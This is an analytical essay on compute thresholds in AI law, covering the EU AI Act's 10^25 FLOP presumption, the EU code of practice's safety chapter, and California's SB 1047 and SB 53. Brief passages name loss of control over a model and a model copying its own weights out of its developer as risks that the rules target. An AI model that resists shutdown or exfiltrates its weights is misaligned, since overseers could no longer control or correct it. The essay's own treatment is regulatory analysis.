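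A threshold of 10^25 was therefore slightly below both models, while 10^26 would have excluded them. On this account, the negotiators picked the round number just under the leading models of the day. That is a reasonable way to turn "the most advanced models" into something a company can calculate, but it involves no estimate of how much compute makes a model dangerous, and it was bound to go out of date once developers built larger models.

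### What counts towards the total

The Act's preamble counts compute used for post-training and for generating synthetic data, which is training material that AI models produce. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute. They argue that research on scaling laws relates a model's performance to its pre-training compute, and that no such evidence exists for a total that includes everything done afterwards. They add that other companies often do the fine-tuning, which makes the total harder to keep up to date.

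Whether to count post-training compute hardly mattered when post-training added 1%. But post-training reportedly made up 20% of the total for DeepSeek-R1. At that share, a developer that uses 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training uses 1.125 × 10^25 FLOP in total. The model is then above the threshold under the preamble's rule, which counts post-training, and below it under Heim and Koessler's, which does not.

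Erben and colleagues, including Heim, start from the opposite default and would count all computation that directly contributes to the finished model's parameters, unless there is a clear reason to exclude it. They also admit that their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier, before reasoning models changed how developers use compute. That is a good reason to prefer the later advice, though it too may soon become outdated.

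Under the rule proposed by Erben and colleagues, a computation counts if it updates the final model's parameters or creates training material that depends on the model's current state. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Before each move, it searched through possible continuations, which took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations. Training the program on the resulting move took about 10^11, some 500 times less, so a count limited to the training step would miss nearly all the computation. Erben and colleagues would count the search because the positions it produced were mainly useful to the version of the program that had produced them.

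Text written by a language model is different, because a developer can use it to train any number of other models. Erben and colleagues would therefore leave the compute that produced it out of a model's training total, just as nobody counts the effort of the people who wrote the rest of the training data. They also argue that auditors would struggle to tell which texts in a dataset were synthetic, let alone which model had written them. They acknowledge that this exclusion departs from the Act's preamble, which counts the compute used to generate synthetic data. The Commission's guidelines also count it, unless the data are publicly accessible.

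The Commission has the stronger argument, at least for data that a company keeps to itself. A company that uses 10^24 operations to write and select its own mathematics exercises does so to make its model more capable, and the presumption is about capability.

Compute is harder to count for combined models. Suppose a company trains ten models with 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP each and joins them into one mixture-of-experts model. The total is 9 × 10^25 FLOP, but Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest of the ten, which leaves the combined model below the threshold. They reason that joining existing models tends to use abilities the models already have rather than create new ones. They concede that a developer could hide compute this way, though they had seen no evidence that anyone would gain from it. But counting the full total would discourage a technique that is common for reasons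 unrelated to the law.

They would also allow providers to leave minor techniques out of their detailed accounts, provided that these together use less than 20% of the compute. The figure roughly matches the remaining error when one takes the geometric mean of the hardware estimate and the design estimate, as they recommend. (For a developer that gets 0.8 × 10^25 by one method and 1.1 × 10^25 by the other, the geometric mean is 0.94 × 10^25, just below the threshold.)

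A 20% allowance is harmless for accounting purposes, but a developer can do a lot with that much of its compute. DeepSeek used about that share of R1's compute to turn an ordinary language model into one that reasons through problems at length. Erben and colleagues would let the regulator demand a full count of the compute used for any technique that worried it, but this helps only if the regulator already knows which techniques to ask about.

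### A lower figure, and a rule for modified models

The lighter duties apply to every general-purpose model, whatever its training compute. Providers must, for example, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. The definition of such a model depends on "significant generality", which has no obvious unit, so the Commission again used compute. Its July 2025 guidelines set an indicative criterion: the model was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. An earlier working paper had suggested 10^22, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two documents by the law firm Orrick.

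The new figure is a hundredth of the systemic-risk threshold and is only a rough measure of generality. Of the Commission's two unnamed examples, the model with 600 million parameters exceeds it and the one with 3.8 billion doesn't, though the smaller model is unlikely to be the more general one. According to Technology's Legal Edge, the guidelines also count a smaller, more efficient variant of a large model as general-purpose if the large model did.

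The Commission's guidelines also cover companies that modify another company's model. Many thousands of businesses fine-tune models they didn't build, and few of them could carry out the duties of a provider. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original amount, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead.

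For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the original training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the systemic-risk threshold. The preference step that refined Tülu 405B used about 1/25,000 of that amount. Even a modification on the scale of DeepSeek-R1's would fall short. If post-training makes up 20% of the total compute, it takes a quarter as much as the original training, which is less than the required third. An outside company could therefore give somebody else's model a new way of reasoning without becoming its provider.

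The one-third rule spares small businesses a burden that would make little sense for most of them. But it is a poor way to find modifications that matter for safety, because the link between compute and capability is weakest in post-training. Erben and colleagues list deciding when a modified model becomes a new one among the remaining challenges, and the Commission's research centre has published a separate study on using changes in behaviour to decide this.

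### How many models are above the threshold

Epoch AI estimated that about 30 publicly available models exceeded 10^25 FLOP in April 2025 and that two exceeded 10^26, according to Kumar and Manning. Erben and colleagues projected the number for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, but their projections ranged from 25 to 2,007 models, which is too wide to be of much use in planning a budget. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, as of April 2026, the number was about to grow by "tens of models" within months.

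Kumar and Manning have made the most detailed forecast. They expect between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028 (90% interval), with a median of 165. For 10^26 operations, the 90% interval is 45 to 148, with a median of 81. They also expect the number of new models above each threshold to rise every year.

The forecast starts by assuming that the total compute the world devotes to AI will grow about 4.1-fold a year. That figure is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, with three times as much weight on the lower one. The forecast assigns 40% of the compute to training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the following two years. It then divides that training compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as between 2017 and 2023.

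In the historical data, models ten times larger received about ten times as much compute as a group. Each larger model also used ten times as much, so the two groups must have contained about the same number of models. If this pattern holds, the number of models within a factor of ten of the largest will stay about the same each year, however big the largest becomes. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for this group is 14 to 16 new models a year. By contrast, the number of models above a fixed threshold grows, because the groups behind the leading one eventually pass it too and older models remain above it.

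The number of models with duties under the Act could be lower or higher than this forecast. It could be lower because some of the models will be sold only in China, and some generate images or video and may not count as general-purpose. It could be higher because the forecast rests on a database of notable models, which misses many obscure ones, and ignores companies that modify a model heavily enough to become providers. The forecast also depends on a subjective weighting of growth rates. But the upward trend doesn't depend on these details, since it follows from a growing supply of compute and a fixed threshold.

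### Whether to raise, lower or replace the number

The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. Under Article 51(3), it "shall" amend the thresholds and add benchmarks and indicators "when necessary" for the thresholds to reflect the state of the art. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes this as a statutory duty, but "when necessary" leaves the Commission considerable discretion. Either Parliament or the national governments can block a change.

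Erben and colleagues advise raising the threshold to 10^26 operations so that it identifies the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They think 10^25 covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that a regulator with limited staff should spend its time on the newest. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people in July 2026. That is roughly one person for each model above the threshold in April 2025, and about one for every five models in Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2028.

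The Commission's staff shortage would be worse if it had to approve each model before release. Under Article 55, providers do the testing, and officials can choose which results to examine closely. A list of 165 models is manageable if 140 of them are known to be old or mediocre. But the providers of those 140 would still bear the cost of complying, which is probably a better argument for raising the threshold than the size of the Commission's staff.

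Raising the threshold to 10^26 operations would only temporarily cover the 10 to 20 models that Erben and colleagues aim for. It would have covered two models in April 2025 and, on Kumar and Manning's median forecast, would cover 81 by the end of 2028. Erben and colleagues therefore recommend reviewing the threshold twice a year. Training compute is growing four- to fivefold annually, so a threshold that is right in January is off by a factor of two by July.

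Another option is to tie the threshold to the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of its compute. According to Kumar and Manning, such a rule would cover between 6 and 35 new models a year. It would also fit the wording of Article 3(64) much better than a fixed number, because it moves with the most advanced models. But a developer planning a training run would need to know how much compute its rivals were using, which they rarely publish. A company could also raise the threshold for everyone else by announcing a very large run. Erben and colleagues worry about both the uncertainty for developers and such strategic disclosures, and on balance prefer continuous assessment by an expert body.

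The case for lowering the threshold is that algorithms improve. A model that needed 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023 might later need only 5 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. If the model's abilities deserved scrutiny in 2023, the same abilities would deserve it in a later model trained with less compute. DeepSeek's models have made this more than a theoretical worry. However, a lower threshold would also cover many older and weaker models, and Erben and colleagues would use it only as a last resort.

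Heim and Koessler think the threshold could reasonably be raised or lowered. Greater efficiency is a reason to lower it. Any evidence that models above it pose little risk is a reason to raise it, as is cheaper training, because smaller companies that can less easily afford to comply also reach the threshold.

Most of the disagreement is about the threshold's purpose. A government that wants early warning of new abilities should look at the largest models and raise its threshold as they grow. A government that wants to examine every model with a certain dangerous ability needs a threshold that falls as that ability takes less compute to achieve. Erben and colleagues leave this choice to policymakers as an open question. The text of the Act favours the first aim, since Article 51(3) refers to the state of the art and Article 3(64) to the most advanced models. But a model that can help with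 a cyberattack can still do so after a better one comes out, so favouring the first aim is a serious weakness in a law whose stated subject is risk.

Raising the threshold would also shift the burden of proof. A provider whose model is above the threshold has to convince the Commission that the model belongs outside the category. Below it, the heavier duties don't apply unless the provider volunteers its model or the Commission makes a case for designating it. If the threshold were 10^26, the Commission would need its own evaluators to make that case for a worrying model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations. A regulator short of staff might prefer a lower threshold, which covers more models but leaves providers to make the case for exemption.

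Heim and Koessler think that risk estimates, capability tests and "effective compute", which adjusts the count of operations for better algorithms, would all track danger more closely than compute does, but all three are much harder to measure. They would therefore combine compute with other measures rather than replace it, using capability tests to catch the most capable models and the number of users to catch the most widely used. Article 51(3) already allows the Commission to add benchmarks, so it could do much of this without new legislation.

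In February 2026 the Commission listed a review of the compute threshold among its priorities for the year in an internal note. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarises the note from a report by the news service MLex. The note lowered the priority of the criteria for systemic risk, though it was unclear whether this meant postponing them beyond 2026. This order is odd, because better criteria would help the Commission designate dangerous models that fall below the threshold, while reviewing only the threshold would leave the Commission as dependent on compute as before.

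By April, experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so, Bertuzzi reported for MLex. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems but left the 10^25 figure in Article 51 unchanged. The Commission gained its power to fine providers on 2 August 2026.

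## The EU code of practice: what providers above the line must show

The Commission published the code of practice on 10 July 2025. The code is voluntary, and providers can use it to show that they comply with Article 55. It is much more detailed than the Article, which sets no acceptable level of risk. If the EU has anything like a standard safety test for AI models, it should be in the code.

The Code's chapters on transparency and copyright concern every general-purpose model. Its third chapter, Safety and Security, concerns only models with systemic risk. *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, estimates that 5 to 15 companies worldwide make such models. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) divide the chapter into ten commitments, each with more specific measures. According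 to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission appointed them as independent experts to lead the drafting. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, called the chapter the "clearest articulation to date" of how the EU expects developers to test and secure models with systemic risk.

### One model's way through the Code

Suppose a company has signed the Code and is about to train a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. It first needs a safety framework, a document stating which dangers it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. The company must confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. It then has five business days to give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

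The Code prescribes the framework's headings, and the company writes most of what goes under them. The company must describe how it decides whether a risk is acceptable, which protections it will add at each level of danger, and when it expects its models to reach the next level. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a template based mainly on the chapter, with example wording for some parts and placeholders for others (METR, 2025). The framework must also name "trigger points" for quick tests during development. The company can define these by training compute, so compute can also be a trigger within the Code, at amounts the company chooses and must justify.

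The next step is to identify the risks. Here the Code itself sets a minimum, because every signatory must examine four:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes attacks or accidents with such materials easier or more harmful.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
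- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

The company must also look for other systemic risks and write scenarios for how each could occur. It cannot drop biological weapons from its list of risks just because its staff find them far-fetched. This is stricter than the interim rule in Biden's order, which let companies choose their own tests.

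The Code gives a method for evaluations, but it doesn't prescribe any particular test or attach a score to the ones it mentions. Testers must work at least as hard to bring out the model's abilities as a realistic attacker would, and where appropriate they must have access to a version with the fewest safeguards. Other researchers should be able to reproduce the results, and the results should hold outside the test environment. The Code suggests a doctorate or three years of relevant work as qualifications for testers, and says that at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most risks and methods.

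The company then estimates how likely and how severe each harm is. Under the Code, it can give a probability distribution or just a single word such as "moderate" or "critical".

### Tiers that the company sets

The company must then compare its findings with its own risk tiers, which it defines mainly by what a model can do. The Code requires these tiers for the four specified risks. They must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. The Code does not set where a tier begins.

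Suppose the company recruits 100 people with no training in biology and gives them a harmless laboratory task that resembles one step in making a pathogen. Half may use the model with its safeguards removed, and half may use only the internet. Fifteen of the 50 people with the model succeed, compared with 10 of the other 50, so the model has raised the success rate from 20% to 30%. The Code lists such experiments, called human uplift studies, among its examples of evaluation methods.

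If the company's framework sets the first dangerous tier at a rise of 25 points, the model has not reached it. A rival that sets the tier at five points would have to treat the same result as dangerous. Both companies can comply with the Code if each has justified its figure.

The Code also requires a safety margin, because testers may have missed some of what the model can do or users may find a way around the safeguards. The margin must be "appropriate", but the Code again gives no figure, and in this example the choice of margin could decide whether the model's risk counts as acceptable. With only 50 people in each group, the 95% interval for the true effect runs from roughly −7 to +27 points. A cautious company that used the top of that range would conclude that its model might have reached even the 25-point tier, while a company that used the central estimate would place it well below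 that tier. The Code mentions sample size and statistical power as signs of a sound evaluation, but it doesn't specify which value in the interval a company should use.

A company may still be able to release a model that reaches a tier. It says in advance which safeguards each tier calls for, then decides whether the risk is acceptable with those safeguards in place. The company can also revise the tiers, but it must record how and why, and send the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it. These requirements make it difficult to change a tier quietly, but the Code does not expressly forbid raising one shortly before a model would reach it.

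Under the chapter's strictest rule, signatories "will only proceed" with developing, selling or using the model if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise they must restrict the model, withdraw it or keep it off the market as necessary, add protections, and repeat the assessment. Neither section 4.2 of Biden's order nor Article 55 contains such a rule. The Code has two features of a safety standard, because a model can fail and failure has a consequence, but it lacks a pass mark set by anyone other than the company.

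The protections must be "appropriate" and robust enough to withstand people who try to defeat them. The Code's examples include filtering the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, and opening access in stages. Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos model to vetted partners, saying it wanted to reduce misuse in cybercrime. An article on Mondaq, a website that republishes law firms' commentary, presents this as an example of what the Code recommends. The example illustrates the recommendation well, though Anthropic might have done the same without the Code.

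Finally, the company sends the AI Office a model report. In it, the company must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, what safety margins it used, and what conditions would invalidate this reasoning. It must also include the evaluation results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can examine the model's behaviour as well as its scores.

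The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, but no official has to approve the model before release. A company that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith can send a shorter interim report and deliver the rest up to 15 business days later. For its most capable models, the company must update the report at least every six months, unless little has changed or a more capable model is about to replace them. The company has to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks.

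If a released model is involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the company has two days to report it. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. Most of the many exact numbers in the Code are deadlines like these, and none sets a limit on how dangerous a model may be.

### A defined attacker

The chapter is most precise about the theft of model weights. Each signatory must set a "security goal" that names the attackers it intends to withstand. These must include outside groups that don't belong to a state, and insiders, including a model trying to copy its own weights out of the company. The glossary describes the outside group as roughly ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. They already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access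 to the company.

This is the Code's closest equivalent to a crash-test dummy. A company could hire ten such professionals, give them €1 million and six months, and see whether they obtained the model's weights. An outsider could repeat the test at another company and compare the results.

However, the Code doesn't require that trial. It calls for frequent red-teaming "as appropriate", and for regular outside security reviews if the company's own expertise is inadequate. It also lists measures such as multi-factor authentication, encryption with at least 256-bit security, and a check at least every six months on who and what can access the weights. A company can replace any of these with another measure that achieves the same objective.

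The minimum attacker that signatories must defend against is also fairly weak for a company whose model interests foreign governments. Signatories must consider "other expected threat actors", but each company decides for itself whether these include an intelligence service with far more than €1 million to spend.

Meeting the Code's security goal makes a model hard to steal, but the model could still be dangerous in the hands of paying customers. The Code exempts a model from the whole security commitment if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. The exemption makes sense because a thief would gain little, but it also shows that the commitment is meant to keep attackers from gaining an advantage, not to establish whether the model is safe.

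### Outside evaluators and "similarly safe" models

Besides running its own tests, a company must have qualified independent evaluators test its model for systemic risks. The evaluators need expertise in the risk concerned and good information security, and they must not depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management. The Code sets no numerical limit on how much of an evaluator's income may come from one customer, which could matter in a field with few evaluators and few customers.

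The company can release the model even if one of these evaluators finds it alarming. But its model report to the AI Office must include any available reports from the evaluators, subject to confidentiality, and describe whether and how their input affected its decision.

One of the two exceptions to the requirement for outside evaluators applies when a company has searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. The company must then allow for the additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

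The second exception is for a model that is "similarly safe" to an existing one, and it is the only part of the chapter in which test scores help settle the outcome under a rule that the company didn't write. The company picks a "safe reference model" that it knows well, usually one of its own. The new model qualifies if it meets three conditions:

- The company foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question.
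- On relevant lightweight benchmarks, the new model scores no higher than the reference model, apart from a negligible margin of error.
- The company knows of no difference in design, abilities or safeguards that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially.

A model that qualifies for a given risk needs no outside evaluators for that risk. If it qualifies for every risk the company has identified, the company can also skip the six-monthly updates to its report.

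This works like a rule that exempts a car from a new crash test if it is no faster or heavier than last year's car and has the same brakes. The rule avoids pointless testing, but it is sound only if last year's car was safe. Under the Code, a model can serve as a reference if it was on the market before July 2025 and there are no reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable, even if it never went through the Code's assessment. A newer model can serve if it has completed the assessment, but the company that made it sets the criteria for whether its risks are acceptable.

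Small increases can also add up as the reference model changes. The Code lets companies disregard minor increases in capability that bring no material increase in risk, and a model that has completed the assessment can become the reference for the next one. If five successive models each scored two points above the last, the fifth would score ten points above the original reference. The third condition should catch this, because the company would by then have good reason to suspect a greater risk, but the company has to notice the increase itself.

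### What following the Code proves

Article 55(2) of the Act, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 55.2*, says that providers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. However, the first objective listed in the Code states that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". A provider that uses neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission that it has "alternative adequate means" of complying.

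A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. It has a stronger legal effect, because a provider that complies with one is presumed to meet the duties it covers. For ordinary products, this presumption applies automatically to manufacturers who rely on the standard once the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal, according to a Commission reply on the European Ombudsman's website. For AI models, the AI Office must also have judged the standard suitable, according to the Act's preamble as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya.

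The difference matters most when a regulator doubts that a provider is complying. If the provider has met a harmonised standard, the regulator has to overcome a presumption in the provider's favour. If the provider has only followed the Code, the regulator can treat that as one piece of evidence and ask for more.

No harmonised standard for the Article 55 duties appears to exist in late 2026. MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reports that the Commission delayed work on standards for general-purpose models to test the Code first. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted a quality management standard in July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*), but the standards the Commission requested from them cover the Act's separate rules on high-risk AI systems (artificialintelligenceact.eu,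 *Standard Setting*).

A harmonised standard for models might not set a limit on acceptable risk either. The Commission could ask for an Article 55 standard that, like those on quality management, covers how a company organises its work. Providers that met it would gain a presumption of conformity even though nobody had set such a limit.

### Who signed, and why some did not

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed all three chapters, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. This number is a weaker sign of support for the safety chapter than it looks, because several of the others are small firms that are unlikely to have trained a model above 10^25 FLOP, so the chapter probably requires nothing of them yet.

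xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. In July 2025 it said that it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation and the copyright provisions went too far. For the purposes of Article 55, xAI is in the same position as OpenAI.

Meta refused to sign any of it. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The second complaint has some basis, since Article 55 doesn't mention risk tiers or a duty to hold back a model that fails the company's own criteria. But the Code is voluntary, and a company can try to comply with the Act in another way. DeepSeek and Alibaba are also missing from the list of signatories, but that doesn't by itself show that either company considered the Code and rejected it.

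Article 55 still binds Meta even though it refused to sign the Code. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider that hasn't signed must explain how its own measures satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with those in the Code. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about what the provider does. For signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they follow the Code.

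A signatory can withdraw at any time. The AI Office reviews the Code at least every two years, and the Commission invites signatories to sign any updated version. This limits how much stricter a later version can become, because a company that dislikes a new limit on risk can decline to sign and make its own case for compliance under Article 55(2). Losing the convenience of the Code may or may not be enough to deter it.

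### Who writes the test, and who can reject it

An obvious criticism of the Code is that it lets developers define the tests they must pass. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the AI Office enforces the law using definitions it has little control over and cannot easily compare. She writes that providers choose what counts as safe, what makes an evaluation conclusive and when to stop testing, but don't have to disclose these as choices or answer for them. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without requiring companies to make particular ones.

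She is right about comparison. The five-point and 25-point tiers in the earlier example would appear in separate frameworks, probably in different units and based on different experiments. Her point about disclosure is too strong for companies that have signed the Code. They must justify their acceptance criteria in the framework and their decision to proceed in the model report. They must also keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment so they can show them to the AI Office on request. A taxonomy would help the public most, since it sees much less of this information.

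Defenders of the Code can reply that a developer which writes its own test must still show it to a regulator that can reject it. The regulator can also demand documents under Article 91 of the Act and evaluate a model itself under Article 92, and Soares reports that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026. One set covered safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models.

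The AI Office looks less understaffed if one counts companies rather than models, since one framework covers all of a company's models. Its safety team of 38, according to Soares, has between two and eight people for each of the estimated 5 to 15 companies.

The grounds on which the Office could reject a test are less clear. If it thought a 25-point tier for biological risk was far too high, it would have to argue that the tier is not "appropriate", which the Code defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating the risk. The company could answer that its rivals use similar tiers. That would be a respectable defence because the Code defines "best practice" as what providers of such models accept as the best methods at the time, so if they all set lenient tiers, those tiers would look like best practice.

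The Code often requires the "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond best practice and which can include research from outside the industry. It also requires every measure to be interpreted in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. The Office could therefore use a good academic study to show that a company's evaluation was out of date. It would be harder to show that a risk tier was too high, because no study can establish how much risk the public ought to accept.

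The AI Office and the companies are still working out what much of the Code means. The Office chairs a taskforce of signatories. Its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, dealt partly with the safety chapter, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. On 28 October the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis with a detailed checklist for one of the ten commitments.

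That commitment concerns which people at a company are responsible for managing risk, and it contains the clearest pass condition in the chapter. The Code presumes that a company has met the measure on responsibilities if, among other things, a board committee oversees risk and the executive who monitors it doesn't also run research or products. A company can therefore tell fairly exactly whether its organisation chart is acceptable, but to find out whether its model is, it has to propose an answer and wait to see whether the AI Office objects.

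If the Office rejected the 25-point tier and published its reasons, other providers would learn that 25 points was too high, though not whether 15 would be acceptable. Several such decisions could gradually produce a limit that applied to everyone, much as courts give meaning to "reasonable care". But the Office would have to publish its decisions, and the Code lets companies keep most of the underlying reports confidential.

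## US state laws: a duty of care, published frameworks and audits

American drivers, doctors and manufacturers owe reasonable care to the people they might injure, and after an accident a court decides what a careful person would have done. In August 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have put a similar duty on developers of the largest AI models and let the state enforce it before an accident, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that use the bill's trigger of 10^26 operations but leave out the duty of care.

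### SB 1047 and unreasonable risk

Scott Wiener's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure in Biden's order, at a cost of more than $100 million at average market prices for cloud computing. It also covered models made by fine-tuning one of these with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million.

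The cost condition would have mattered more each year. At the low rental price that Heim and Koessler assume, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. Because the number of operations a dollar buys doubles about every two years, the same sum would buy about 5.7 × 10^26 four years later. A state agency was to update the compute threshold by 2027 and annually after that, but the $100 million could change only with inflation. If the agency had found that models trained with 10^25 operations were dangerous and lowered the threshold to match, the bill would still not have covered them, because they cost far less than $100 million to train.

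Before training began, a developer would have had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol with a testing procedure. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. Critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little supervision in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

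SB 1047 would have barred a developer from releasing a model, or using it for anything except training and evaluation, if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or enable such a harm. The attorney general could have asked a court to stop a violation. If the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the court could also have imposed a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, and up to 30% for later violations. The EU's code also tells companies not to proceed when the risk is unacceptable, but it lets each company set its own criteria for what is acceptable, while SB 1047 would have let a court overrule the company.

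The bill had at least one gap that its drafters probably didn't intend. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from sources other than a covered model. This exclusion makes sense for information in textbooks, but it also applied to information from models too small to be covered, such as one trained with 5 × 10^25 operations. If people could already get the recipe for a nerve agent from such a model, the bill might not have applied to harm from a larger model that produced the same recipe.

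### Who would have decided what was reasonable

An early draft of the California bill contained something closer to a pass-or-fail safety test. According to Foley's *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a law firm's summary, a developer would have decided for itself whether its model qualified for a "positive safety determination". To qualify, the developer would have needed to reasonably believe that the model neither had a hazardous capability nor came close to having one, allowing for a margin of safety and for later modifications. The final bill dropped the determination and relied on reasonable care and unreasonable risk.

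Under a well-known formula for reasonable care, from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, a careful person takes a precaution if it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. For example, a $2 million safeguard against a cyberattack that would do $500 million of damage is worth its cost if it lowers the probability of the attack by more than 0.4 percentage points. Nobody can estimate the probability of an unprecedented attack anywhere near that precisely, so the formula shows what a court would need to know but doesn't help it much in reaching a decision.

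The developer would have made the judgment first, when it wrote its protocol. The bill required it to state the protocol's requirements objectively enough for a third party to tell whether it had followed them. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year. If the attorney general sued, a court would have made the final judgment.

The California Legislature listed four considerations for deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care: the quality of its protocol, how closely it had followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously it had investigated and managed the risks. The comparison with other developers would have helped a careless developer if the rest of the industry was careless too, and the EU code's definition of best practice has the same weakness. But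 under the bill all four considerations were "relevant but not conclusive", so a court could have found that the whole industry had failed to take reasonable care.

The bill would also have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with seats for an expert in weapons of mass destruction, an AI safety expert, a cybersecurity expert, two academics, and one member each from industry and the open-source community. No member could have a financial interest in a company that the board regulated. Each year, a state agency would have issued guidance, subject to the board's approval, on preventing unreasonable risks, including more specific requirements under the developers' duties. Developers would only have had to consider the guidance. But a developer that ignored a published limit from such a board would have struggled to persuade a court that it had been careful, so the guidance could gradually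 have become a safety standard in practice.

SB 1047 would therefore have made an unsafe release illegal before anybody had defined "unsafe" in terms that a developer could test. Traffic law also imposes a general duty of care, which requires drivers to allow for hazards such as fog even when they are within the speed limit. But courts have more than a century of road accidents to learn from. The first court to hear a case under SB 1047 would have had to rely on expert witnesses, who would probably have disagreed about how likely a catastrophe was.

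### Newsom's objection to size

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that the main question was whether to regulate models by their cost and compute or to "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". He thought a law focused on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

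Newsom had a good point about specialised models. Biden's order set a lower threshold for models trained on biological data, and SB 1047 did not. But this is a reason to add a second trigger, and the veto left large models without any state duties too.

His objection about the setting is weaker. A model that can help somebody design a pathogen can do so from any laptop, whether or not a hospital or a bank also uses it. Developers would have borne the same costs for a large model that only summarised emails, but they rarely spend $100 million on a model with such limited use.

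Newsom's alternative was to evaluate the actual risks, which SB 1047 already required of developers whose models met the trigger. A state can't evaluate every model, so it needs a simpler way to choose which ones to evaluate. Newsom seems to have accepted this. On 29 September 2025, a year after the veto, he signed another of Wiener's bills, with the same threshold of 10^26 operations.

### SB 53: publish a framework and follow it

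After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to design a policy for the most advanced models, according to *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the new bill. The law came after Congress failed to impose a moratorium on state AI laws, according to the law firm Skadden's briefing, *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025).

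GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), a bill tracker's copy of the law, defines a "frontier developer" as a company that has trained, or started to train, a general model using more than 10^26 operations. The operations count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, a point the Commerce Department's proposed rule had left open. A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

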